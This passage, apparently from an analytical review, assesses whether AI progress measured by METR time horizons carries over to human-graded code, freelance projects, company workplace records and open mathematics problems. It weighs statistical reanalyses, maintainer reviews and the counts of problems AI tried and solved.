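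To test whether their curve was better than METR's, Nguyen and Fithian grouped related tasks into 79 families and split the families into five groups. They fitted the curve to four groups, predicted the results on the fifth, and repeated this for each group. Their method beat METR's on all 12 measures of prediction quality. Most of the improvement came from systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, mainly from the GPT-4 era. Some of the new horizon estimates fell outside METR's original 95% confidence intervals.

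The effect on the overall trend is small. The old and new methods give nearly the same horizons for the strongest systems, because those horizons are well beyond the flat stretch. Nguyen and Fithian also plotted each system's estimated ability without converting it into minutes, and after rescaling, these estimates were almost identical to METR's published horizons. METR's chart therefore seems to track ability on these tasks very well, even where the number of minutes is wrong.

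The flat stretch, where tasks take people longer without getting much harder, matters more for comparisons between kinds of work. A small improvement in ability might multiply the horizon by ten on one kind of task and by only two on another, if the first horizon is crossing a flat stretch at the time. The large gap between the two trends would then come from how difficulty converts to human time. Evaluators can guard against this by plotting difficulty against human time for each kind of task before they compare doubling times.

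Time horizons could also rise faster or slower than ability as tasks get longer. The 228 tasks in the reanalysis take people up to about 30 hours, so they can't show whether difficulty keeps rising steadily on the much longer tasks that METR has since added. If tasks of 50 and 500 hours turned out to be about equally hard for AI, a small gain in ability could produce a large increase in the horizon. Horizons could also stall while models continued to improve, if difficulty rose very steeply with task length.

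Nguyen and Fithian also found that a system's repeated attempts at the same task have the same result more often than METR's curve implies. If success depended only on a task's length and the system's overall ability, all of a system's attempts at a task would have the same result about 60% of the time, but they did 83% of the time. This fits GPT-5's record of always solving some two-hour tasks and never solving others. It also means that repeating a task adds less information than running a new one.

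None of this tests whether METR's tasks are representative of other work. Nguyen and Fithian list that as the first condition for a valid time horizon and assume it holds. They also cite a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues, which found that across a broad range of economically relevant tasks, the time people needed was a poor predictor of AI success. If that is typical of messy work, time horizons may be the wrong way to measure AI progress on it. Even if the time horizon did not double steadily on such work, AI could still be improving.

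### Too few tasks and unreliable times

The forum post *How to game the METR plot* objects that some of the estimates rest on very few tasks. METR had only six tasks between two and four hours long when it tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and most came from cybersecurity contests. The model solved none of them. The post suggests that Anthropic may have avoided training it on such contests for safety reasons, and that any developer who trained on them could lengthen its model's horizon considerably.

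The tasks METR later added to its collection make this harder, but a developer could still lengthen its model's time horizon by training on a wide range of checkable software tasks.

The statistical method also contained an error, described in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026). Correcting it shortened recent models' horizons by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier ones. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a 20% reduction equals only about five weeks of progress, and it is much smaller than the uncertainty in the estimate for Opus 4.6.

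The 80% horizons may need a larger correction. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, argues that they are about ten times too long. METR's curve describes a task of typical difficulty for its length, but real tasks of the same length vary a lot in difficulty, and the hard ones shorten the horizon more than the easy ones extend it. To succeed on 80% of all one-hour tasks, an AI must handle many of the unusually hard ones. Moss estimates that the correction would still delay forecasts by no more than about a year, because it shortens the horizons without much changing how fast they grow. This is consistent with METR's latest rate, at which a tenfold increase (3.3 doublings) takes 12 months.

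Errors in the human completion times could affect every time-horizon estimate. METR treats a task's length as exact, but sometimes only one or two people have completed it, and the average excludes people who tried and failed. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with these sources of uncertainty included.

Accounting for failed human attempts lengthened the horizons by 28% to 47%. A task that half of people fail is harder than it appears from the successful times alone. Including uncertainty about the human times also widened the confidence intervals by 14%. If METR's times were all too high or all too low by the typical difference between individual people, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3.

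The doubling time was much more stable, changing by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that multiplies all the task times by the same number doesn't affect it. For example, if every task really takes 2.3 times as long, a horizon that seemed to rise from 2 hours to 8 actually rose from 4.6 hours to 18.4, which is still two doublings.

METR's absolute time horizons are too uncertain for 27 hours to be an exact description of what AI can do, even on tidy software tasks. But errors in the human times are unlikely to have produced the rapid improvement. They also can't explain a gap in horizon length as large as the one in computer use, which is a factor of 40 to 100, because the errors amount to a factor of only 2.3.

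ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to more capable people. If so, the human times would be too short, and the error would grow with task length, so it would not cancel out of the doubling time. METR would then have underestimated the horizons of recent models, which depend most on the long tasks, and the rate of improvement on these software tasks. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check.

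## What human graders and workplace records show

Nearly all the time horizons above come from tasks that a program scored. Automatic grading is cheap and repeatable, but it covers only what somebody wrote a test for. In holistic grading, a qualified person decides whether they could use the work as it stands. If AI models have mainly become better at passing automatic checks, their gains should shrink when people do the grading.

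### Code that passes its tests and still needs work

In METR's *Research Update* from August 2025, an AI agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source software projects. Each task had taken the projects' own developers between 20 minutes and four hours, with an average of 1.3 hours. METR ran the developers' tests, which the agent had never seen, on the agent's code. METR staff then read 15 of the attempts and judged whether the project could merge each one into its shared code without substantial extra work.

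The agent's code passed the tests 38% of the time. None of the 15 attempts that METR read was fit to merge, including four that had passed every test.

| Defect | 11 attempts that failed the tests | 4 attempts that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 1 of 4 |
| Too few tests written for the new code | 91% | 4 of 4 |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 3 of 4 |
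| Formatting or similar errors | 73% | 3 of 4 |
| Other poor code quality | 64% | 2 of 4 |

Apart from errors in the core function, the defects were about as common in code that passed as in code that failed. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair an attempt that had passed, about a third of the time the original developers took to do the whole task. All-or-nothing grading gives such an attempt no credit, although it might save a developer time.

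METR's sample included only four test-passing attempts. Even if half of all such attempts were fit to merge, METR would have had a 1 in 16 chance of finding none. The two projects also had unusually strict standards, and METR used a basic agent.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) describes a larger experiment. Four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 code changes by five AI models, without knowing who or what had written them. Maintainers decide which changes go into a project, but they can be inconsistent, so METR also showed them 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of those. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68, which turns a raw rate of 34% into 50%.

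Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests. The models' average acceptance rate was 24 percentage points below their average test score. Some rejected changes had poor style, while others broke code elsewhere or didn't fix the original problem.

The rise in acceptance of test-passing code, from zero in the first study to about half in the second, doesn't measure progress because the tasks and grading differed. The human solutions in the second study changed about 17 lines on average, compared with more than 500 in the first. METR also asked maintainers in the second study to ignore missing tests, a defect in all four passing attempts in the first study, in 2025. In both studies the agents worked without feedback from a reviewer, whereas human developers can usually revise their code after review. METR thinks better instructions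 could fix many of the problems.

### Whether the gap between tests and maintainers is growing

The 2025 study covered only one model, so it can't show a trend. METR saw partial progress on documentation and style. It thought the agents might be improving at these as quickly as at core functionality, but from a lower starting point.

The 2026 study covered models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. Their test scores rose faster than their acceptance rates by 9.6 percentage points a year, with a standard error of 5.5, so the difference was not statistically significant by the usual threshold. When METR included only models that were the best available at release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. The gap between test scores and acceptance rates grew in two of the projects but seemed to shrink in the third.

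METR also published the difference without dividing by 0.68. The two versions imply that test scores averaged about 58% and rose about 28 points a year, while adjusted acceptance rates averaged about 33% and rose about 18 points a year. Each rose by roughly half its average every year, so the gap between the trends in percentage points disappears when they are compared as ratios.

The reasons for rejection show that the main improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality, which the tests don't measure. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that models improved only at what a program could check.

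Automatic tests can also be too strict. OpenAI audited 27.6% of SWE-bench Verified, choosing problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of those problems had tests that rejected working solutions. That is about 16% of the whole benchmark. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that developers write such tests to confirm one particular change, so the tests may reject a different change that works equally well. METR found little of this in its own sample, where maintainers reviewed failed attempts at 27 problems and would have accepted a solution to only one. But METR tested older models, and wrong code probably caused more of their failures.

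Faulty tests limit how high test scores can go but not what maintainers accept, so the gap between the two could narrow partly because the scores had stopped reflecting improvement.

### Freelance projects that people judge

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence against premise three, the claim that gains on other tasks are much smaller. It includes 240 projects that freelancers had completed in fields such as product design, architecture, animation, game development and data analysis. Each project comes with the client's brief, any files the freelancer needed, and the finished work. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours.

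The researchers left out work that requires conversation with a client, such as tutoring, and work whose results take a long time to appear, such as raising a website's search ranking. Three human graders compare each AI result with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good.

In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. The successes were mostly in audio editing, image generation, report writing and interactive charts. Nearly half of the failed attempts looked unprofessional, and more than a third were incomplete (for example, a video that stopped after a few seconds). Some agents delivered files that would not open or drew the same house differently from each angle.

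According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% in November 2026, while Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%. The best score had risen by 38.8 percentage points in 13 months. That is less than the 48.9 points that models once gained in a year on GPQA's multiple-choice science questions, but it is not the small gain that premise three predicts.

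The steep rise in scores may exaggerate the underlying improvement. A project succeeds only if every important part is good enough, since a client will reject a film with good pictures and unusable sound. If a project has ten such parts, a model that gets each one right 69% of the time would succeed on about 2.5% of projects, and one that gets each right 91.5% of the time would succeed on about 41%. The low early scores would then have hidden real ability. Long software tasks can behave the same way, so this isn't a reason to discount the freelance projects alone.

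The projects also suit AI better than most office work does. The brief and files are in one place, and the agent doesn't have to find out what a colleague meant or notice that the client has asked for the wrong thing. The index shows fast progress on varied and often visual work whose quality a person must judge, but it doesn't cover work that depends heavily on unwritten context.

Even so, it makes the broad form of premise three hard to defend. Premise two, which attributes the gains to the features of the tasks, could still be true, because developers may have built AI graders for design and animation and trained on many similar projects. But then they would have found a way to improve AI on work that a simple program can't check, and users would benefit whether or not the models had become more capable in general.

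A score of 41.3% means that most projects do not meet a client's standard. The 2025 failures may not predict which projects still fail, because a model that has learned to deliver complete files can still produce work that falls short on taste.

### What OpenAI and Google report from their own work

Workplace records cover requests that nobody designed as a test. In September 2026 OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether coding agents had done what its researchers asked, and to sort the requests by how long a person would have needed. From January to July, success rates generally rose across several lengths of task. However, researchers had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. The analysis left out requests whose outcome was uncertain.

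In November, OpenAI published a second set of figures in *Research acceleration*, using an updated method that counted only success without human help. The first two rows below show the results for March and October, as reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The last two rows are a rough calculation, made by assuming that tasks in the two bands take about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the midpoints when length is measured in doublings, and fitting METR's time-horizon curve through the two points.

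| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2-to-4-hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4-to-8-hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% time horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% time horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

On these figures, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months. That is slower than the 3.6-month doubling time METR reported for its checkable tasks in November, but far from stagnation. The 80% horizon hardly moved, because success rates rose proportionally more on the longer tasks, which flattened the fitted curve. It also lies far below two hours, outside the two bands, so the estimate depends on the curve having the right shape there.

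OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed what they gave to agents. The figures understate progress if researchers handed over harder work as agents improved, but overstate it if they learned which jobs agents do well and chose those. The September post does say that researchers were delegating longer and higher-level tasks.

Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of requests to monitor training runs for problems, but on only 25% of requests to write code for inference and serving, the systems that run a finished model for users. The other 75% of inference and serving requests can include jobs that an agent finished after a researcher helped, although Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, describes them all as failures. If monitoring's share of these two kinds of request grew from 50% to 80%, the combined success rate would rise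 from 52% to 68% without any improvement in the agents.

Writing code is the usual example of AI-friendly work, so its low score shows that the label can be a poor guide to how well AI does a particular job. Code for a large live system may have to work with parts the agent has never seen, and it may have to be fast as well as correct. The serving tasks may also have been longer.

Researchers found the agents useful enough that the median respondent, asked a hypothetical question, would have given up 40% of their team's headcount to keep access to them. But The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that researchers also criticised the agents' judgment and complained of "AI slop". The researchers credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce important insights for training GPT-6.2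 Astra.

Anthropic instead measures the share of work that Claude "leads", meaning that Claude does most of the work from a broad request under human supervision. It estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. This measure counts supervised work that OpenAI's would exclude, and it relies partly on Claude's own ratings, so the two companies' percentages aren't directly comparable.

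Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concludes that AI is automating some parts of the company's AI research and development, with people still involved, but has not significantly accelerated the process from end to end.

### Naam's factors of 33 and 41

Naam bases his critique of AI forecasts on records like these. He compares OpenAI's internal horizon with METR time horizons converted from models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and gets a factor of 33 at an 80% success rate. The same comparison gives 41 for Google. He finds ratios of 111 and 114 for the original *AI 2027* scenario, a forecast of rapid progress towards superintelligence.

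Naam also compares the companies' figures with an estimate of 26.7 hours for the best model available on 1 September. He puts that at 133 times OpenAI's horizon and 177 times Google's, which implies horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

The OpenAI figure is plausible because it is close to the 16 minutes in the table above, which comes from a different calculation using OpenAI's published success rates. Google's conclusion that people remain involved is consistent with a short horizon, but it doesn't confirm the 9-minute figure.

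Naam's estimate of 26.7 hours is much less secure. It is for 80% success, whereas the 27 hours that Kinniment and colleagues measured in November was for 50%. On a typical METR curve, the 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon, which would make it about 5.4 hours, or 27 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. Replacing the extrapolation with METR's measurement therefore lowers the ratio from 133 to about 27, which is close to Naam's lower ratio of 33. That lower ratio already compares the companies' figures with estimates for the same models, which is probably why it holds up better.

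The ratio also depends on the success rate. At 50%, METR's 27 hours is only about 12 times the 2 hours 13 minutes implied by OpenAI's records.

### How much context and impossible requests could explain

METR's tasks and OpenAI's requests are different kinds of work, and they are also timed differently. METR's times come from people new to the task, while the bands for OpenAI's requests more likely reflect how long the work takes someone who knows the company's code. On METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. If the same were true at OpenAI, a job that takes a researcher 2 hours 13 minutes would take an outsider between 11 and 40 hours. METR's 27 hours falls inside that range, so familiarity with the code could by itself account for the whole gap at 50% success. At 80%, it would reduce Naam's factor of 33 to between about 2 and 7.

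That adjustment relies on five issues in one organisation's code, so the true factor at OpenAI could be very different. It also suits only one of two reasonable purposes. An AI agent usually starts without an insider's knowledge, so comparing it with an outsider is a fairer test of its skill. But a manager deciding whether to hire another researcher needs to know how much of an insider's time the agent can replace.

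In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin uses the same finding to argue that METR's published horizons are too long. He says METR's contractors were slow because they lacked relevant expertise, and that METR paid them by the hour with only uncertain bonuses for speed. He also thinks experts would save more time on long tasks than on short ones. If so, METR's estimate of the doubling time would also be too short, because the horizons would have grown more slowly than it reported.

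Impossible requests could explain part of the gap at 80%, which is another objection Naam considers. Test designers try to remove tasks that nobody can complete, but researchers may unknowingly ask for an experiment that can't work. If one request in ten is impossible, an agent has to succeed on 89% of the rest to reach 80% overall. On a typical METR curve, this divides the 80% horizon by 2.2 but the 50% horizon by only 1.3. If one request in five is impossible, even a perfect agent couldn't exceed 80%.

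OpenAI's strict definition of success has a similar effect. A researcher may interrupt an agent after changing their mind or thinking of something to add. METR's agents have fixed instructions and nobody to interrupt them.

Together, these explanations could account for most or all of the gap in task length, but they don't invalidate OpenAI's records, in which its agents completed fewer than half of the two-to-four-hour requests alone. The freelance projects provide a rough check on the October curve. Extended to 11.5-hour tasks, the curve predicts a success rate of about 25%, and GPT-6 Astra scored about 21% on freelance projects with that median length. The two kinds of work differ so much that the agreement may be luck, but both rates are well below what a 27-hour horizon would suggest.

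Naam's claim that the gap is growing is harder to assess. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted, and the rough calculation from March to October gives a similar result. But the same success rates imply that the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold, so they don't support the general claim that AI barely improved on real work. Agents seem to have become able to do much longer jobs some of the time before they could do short ones reliably.

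Witkin notes that the 80% horizon on METR's tasks has improved at a similar rate to the 50% horizon. If OpenAI's two horizons really did diverge, reliability improved more slowly on its internal work than on METR's tests. That would be the kind of trend gap premise three describes, though only at high success rates. The divergence could also come from researchers giving agents harder requests, or from a fixed share of requests that no agent could complete. OpenAI could distinguish these explanations by rerunning a sample of March's requests with October's agents and having researchers grade the results.

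## Mathematics: whether AI solved only the problems that suited it

Mathematics is a good place to test premise two, which attributes AI's gains to the features of AI-friendly tasks rather than to wider ability. Open problems in mathematics are public, and mathematicians had opinions about their importance long before AI could solve any of them. By contrast, outsiders can't inspect the requests that OpenAI's researchers gave their agents, so they can't tell whether the successful ones were unusually well suited to AI.

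If AI has solved only the mathematics problems that suited it, most of those problems should be obscure, because many people have already failed to solve the famous ones. Most of the solutions should be counterexamples (single cases that prove a general claim false) or other things a computer can find by searching, and they should come mainly from a few fields where examples are easy to compute. The solved problems should also be a small fraction of those AI tried, with little reported about the failures.

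### The Erdős problems

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed thousands of problems, many of them short and easy to state. They were scattered across more than 1,000 papers until 2023, when the mathematician Thomas Bloom began collecting them on a website. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), AI companies realised that the list could serve as a benchmark. Most of the problems are in number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, where language models had done better than in other fields. Bloom had also worked out the most sensible reading of each ambiguous problem, so models didn't have to resolve the ambiguity themselves.

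People had paid far more attention to some of the problems than to others. Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* describes them as ranging from minor curiosities to central open problems. There were hundreds of them, so even a system with uneven ability was likely to solve some.

Some of the problems credited to AI had already been solved. In October 2025 Kevin Weil of OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, the model had only found existing solutions. That Christmas two young enthusiasts, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, announced an AI solution to Problem 333. A few hours later another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it in a 1977 paper. In January 2026 a team led by Google DeepMind reported that, of 700 problems Bloom's site listed as open, its system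 had solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more.

Finding a forgotten proof is useful, but it takes a different skill from devising a new one. It also shows that some problems were considered open only because nobody had found the existing proof.

Barreto and Price got a new solution to Problem 728 in January. They had learned that GPT-5.2 made little progress if they told it that nobody knew the answer, so they presented the problem as easier than it was.

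Up to this point, the record fitted premise two fairly well. When researchers introduced a benchmark of unsolved problems in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, they asked whether the Erdős problems AI had solved were significant and how hard people had tried to solve them before.

Neither doubt applies to the unit distance problem, which Erdős posed in 1946. The problem is to find how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart when *n* points lie on a plane. Erdős conjectured that the number can grow only slightly faster than *n*, and mathematicians generally believed him. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had found a counterexample.

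As premise two would predict, the result was a counterexample to an Erdős conjecture, but finding it took more than simple trial and error. It used tools from algebraic number theory, a distant field that nobody had successfully applied to the problem. Fields Medalist Tim Gowers wrote that he would have recommended the paper to a leading journal without hesitation. Mathematicians improved the result within weeks, and four of them, including Bloom, used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture.

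### Problems that mathematicians cared about

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), the papers fully solved 63% of the problems and solved special cases of another 27%. Within four days, OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs, and 14 others had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for work at this level.

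The problems were well known. One was the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimization problems, it is intractable to find an approximate answer even slightly better than the one a standard method gives. Aaronson (2026) writes in *The Mathocalypse* that his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had been working towards a proof for as long as he had known her.

Another result concerned the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics. The hypothesis is that all the zeros that matter of a certain function have real part 1/2. These zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. OpenAI's model proved that none of them has a real part above 7/8. Mathematicians had previously been able to rule out only a thin, narrowing part of that range. Six weeks later, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the full hypothesis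 with Claude. The formal proof runs to 17 million lines of the proof language Lean, according to Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*.

Famous examples could still be exceptions, so *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted how many had been settled. Of the 100 most-mentioned problems, 32 were settled in the six months before the analysis appeared on 2 December, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The most settled in any single year of that period was four, so the recent annual rate is 16 times the old record and at least 70 times the earlier average.

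Counting mentions is a crude way to rank problems, but it guards against the temptation to decide, once a machine has solved a problem, that it was never important. The group theorist Xiaolei Wu noticed some mathematicians dismissing problems this way within a day of the October release.

However, the ranking measures how much attention problems get, not how difficult they are. A problem with a well-known name is easier to count than one that each author describes differently, and a problem in a crowded field gets more mentions than an equally deep one in a small field. If the count includes papers from 2026, AI solutions may have moved some problems up the list. Related problems can also be solved together, so 32 resolved problems need not mean 32 separate breakthroughs. For example, four other papers in the October release cite the result on the Riemann zeros. Correcting for these weaknesses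 could change the count, but it would not reduce a list headed by problems like the Riemann hypothesis to minor curiosities.

ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) used a different ranking method and led to a similar answer. Language models compared pairs of problems for importance, and a statistical model combined the comparisons into a ranking. The language models learned about mathematics largely from human writing, so this ranking may partly reflect the same attention.

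Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI's October proofs covered 90 of these 500 problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems. If those included all of the top 500, the model got results on 18% of the top 500 and about 8% of the other 3,500. If they included fewer of the top 500, the difference was larger.

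Premise two predicts the opposite, that AI would do better on problems fewer people cared about. But OpenAI may have put more effort into famous problems. It has said that the result on the Riemann zeros did not come from its standard procedure. The rest of the 4,000 problems were not obscure either, since Leech and colleagues call them all major open problems.

### Proofs and counterexamples

AI is well suited to finding counterexamples because a computer can often test each candidate directly. Proving that a statement holds in infinitely many cases requires a general argument, because a computer can't test them all.

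Of the 372 results in the October release, 78 (21%) were counterexamples. djbinder found about the same share, a fifth, among AI results on the 300 most-mentioned problems. About a quarter of human results on those problems over the past decade were counterexamples.

If AI could solve problems only by finding counterexamples, nearly all of its solutions would be counterexamples, so these figures rule that out. They are weaker evidence that AI relies on counterexamples less than people do. With 50 results, for example, the standard error on a share of one fifth would be about 6 percentage points, too large to distinguish it from a quarter.

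The share also depends on how many of the conjectures were false. People had usually already looked for simple counterexamples to the famous ones, so any remaining counterexamples were probably well hidden. A fairer test would use statements that mathematicians had privately settled, half of them true and half false. An AI that was good only at finding counterexamples would do much better on the false half.

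The unit distance result shows that finding a counterexample isn't always a matter of search. Search can also help prove general statements. Mathematicians proved the four-colour theorem, a general statement about maps, by having a computer work through an enormous number of cases. Counting counterexamples therefore gives only a rough idea of how much AI relies on search.

The proofs give some idea of what else the models can do. In 2007 Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg asked whether a quantum computer could efficiently carry out any operation on its quantum bits by consulting a suitable source of ordinary yes-or-no answers. OpenAI's model proved that it can, though most experts expected the opposite. A model that only slightly extended familiar arguments would be less likely to overturn such an expectation.

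Moshkovitz found that the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture relied on a completely new and bizarre code. The paper on the Riemann zeros seems closer to existing work, since its stated contribution is to make two existing comparison methods compatible. Like human mathematicians, AI seems to have contributed new constructions in some cases and skilfully combined known ones in others.

### Strong and weak fields

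Some mathematicians expected AI to remain much better in some fields than in others. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto argued this in an Epoch AI interview, *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, which was online by March 2026. He thought models were better than he was at proving certain inequalities, probably because training data was plentiful and a model could explore the question by writing code. He found them "just not that good" in number theory and in algebraic geometry, which studies shapes defined by equations.

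In algebraic geometry, he said, a model would mostly look for the statement in the literature and add one or two steps of reasoning. He expected that a model asked to keep searching for interesting new examples in the field would fail essentially every time. He also said that models could not do any task that takes a person six months.

That is a version of premise two within mathematics, and it was a reasonable reading of the evidence at the time. Litt had already bet against AI in March 2025, when he argued on social media that people were exaggerating its prospects. Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills* reported on 10 August 2026 that he had conceded the bet, which was over whether AI could write a paper worthy of a prestigious journal. The next day, Litt's *The End of Mathematics* (2026) discussed a future in which AI was "robustly superhuman at mathematics". He accepted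 this as a starting point from a workshop he had attended at OpenAI, but it was not his own forecast.

Number theory soon stopped being an obvious weak spot. Besides the result on the Riemann zeros, the October release included a proof that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. That proof relies on two other results from the release, one of them about elliptic curves, which are studied in both number theory and algebraic geometry. The proof of the full Riemann hypothesis followed in November. The interview describes how models performed at the time and is no longer a good guide to the fields where they are weak.

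The results also extended well beyond number theory. In September, Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) listed results by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in areas including combinatorics, coding theory, group theory and high-dimensional geometry. In October, Leech and colleagues described OpenAI's results as covering most broad areas of mathematics.

*Proofs and Prompts*, a blog about AI and mathematics, collected specialists' first reactions to the October release in *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). Wu writes there that the list contained almost all the major open problems in his field, though he was relieved that one, the Whitehead conjecture, was still open. He also noticed major results in topology, which studies the properties of shapes that stretching doesn't change. Roman Sauer recognised one of his own techniques, which replaces one kind of geometric object with another, in solutions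 to two problems that he thought "could not be farther apart".

A full breakdown by field would need the number of problems AI tried in each field as well as the number it solved. Without that, the ProofAtlas list allows a partial check. Its top 500 includes 34 problems in combinatorics and discrete geometry and 57 in theoretical computer science. If the model's 90 successes had all come from those two areas, it would have solved 90 of the 91 problems in them, and the other successes that Wu and Leech and colleagues describe could not have happened.

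Litt's interview also contains a good reason not to generalize too far from any pattern of strengths. Only three or four models could do serious mathematics at the time, and they tended to solve the same problems. Human mathematicians differ far more, and each has strong and weak subjects. If one mathematician proved several theorems in combinatorics and none in topology, nobody would conclude that topology was unsuited to people. Similarly, if a few similar models do better in one field than another, the gap may reflect those models more than AI in general.

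AI is no longer confined to the few mathematical fields where it began, but this doesn't show what caused the spread. Litt suspected that OpenAI's own experts in optimization had generated a lot of training data for that subject, and a company could do the same for topology and group theory.

### How many problems AI tried

The prediction that AI solves only a small fraction of the problems it tries is correct. Several of the attempts have a known or rumoured total:

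| Attempt | Problems tried | New results | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, January 2026 | 700 | 4 | 0.6% |
| DeepMind, May 2026 | 353 | 9 | 2.5% |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | about 500 (rumoured) | 10 | 2% |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | about 4,000 | 372 | 9% |

The October figure is about 6% if only full solutions are counted. Both DeepMind attempts drew on Erdős problems, but the second used only those already written in formal logic, which are easier for a machine to handle. The success rate rose between the two DeepMind attempts and was highest on OpenAI's October list, but the problems, models and computing budgets all differed, so the table doesn't measure a trend.

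Companies have not always reported how many problems they attempted. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents its August results as "a selection". The company said each had cost less than $2,000, but Willison (2026) noticed that it did not say how many problems it had spent money on without solving. A month later, theHigherGeometer (2026) passed on a rumour that the team had tried about 500. If that is right and the failures cost as much as the successes, OpenAI could have spent up to $100,000 for each result.

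In October OpenAI did disclose how many problems it had tried. Its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computing used per result at roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive tier. Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that this would cost between $100 and $1,000. If each failed attempt used as much computing as a successful one, including the failures would make the total per result about 11 times as high, or 32 hours and between $1,000 and $11,000. Even that would be cheap compared with the time mathematicians had spent on the same problems.

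Leech and colleagues contrast the 9% with the 45% success rate in an earlier OpenAI announcement. They also infer that OpenAI can't have used thousands of cooperating agents, as it had before. The October problems may have been harder, the model may have had less computing power per problem, or both.

A low rate alone is not evidence for premise two, because open problems are by definition ones that nobody has solved. The premise depends on whether the problems that AI solved suited it better than those it failed to solve. To test this, specialists who don't know which problems the model solved could rate all 4,000 for features such as how easily a computer can generate examples. Ratings that predicted success much better than chance would support the premise. This test would require the full list, and Henry Wilton, one of the mathematicians whose reactions *Proofs and Prompts* collected,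 complained that OpenAI had not explained how it selected the problems.

Another way to deal with selection is to let somebody else choose the problems. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) considers counting solutions to problems on earlier lists by mathematicians such as David Hilbert and Ben Green. METR calls this a crude metric, but a developer can't add easy problems to a list that already exists. In August, METR thought AI had probably accelerated discovery in mathematics but that the effect was hard to measure.

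First Proof is a test of this kind, with ten research problems in each round. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says that leading experts set the first round, and that at least two of its problems had been open for years before the experts solved them. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports that in June the best model correctly answered six or seven of the ten problems in the second round. That is a much higher rate than on open problems, probably in part because someone had already solved each of the ten. The result also shows that AI could solve most of a small set of research problems that its developers had not selected.

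### What all these problems have in common

The evidence refutes the narrow claim that AI solved only the mathematical problems that suited it. AI solved famous problems in many fields, and most of the solutions did not rely on finding a counterexample. AI failed on most of the problems it tried, but the known failures do not show that it succeeded only on problems that suited it.

Gains in mathematics don't show that AI has improved as much at other kinds of work. Even the hardest open problem in mathematics has most of the features of an AI-friendly task, including a complete statement and failed attempts that do no harm. Comparing the Riemann hypothesis with a minor Erdős problem shows what happens when difficulty changes and these features stay the same, but not how well AI would do without them. A lawyer negotiating a contract, for example, has to work out what the other side wants,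 which nobody has to do to prove a theorem.

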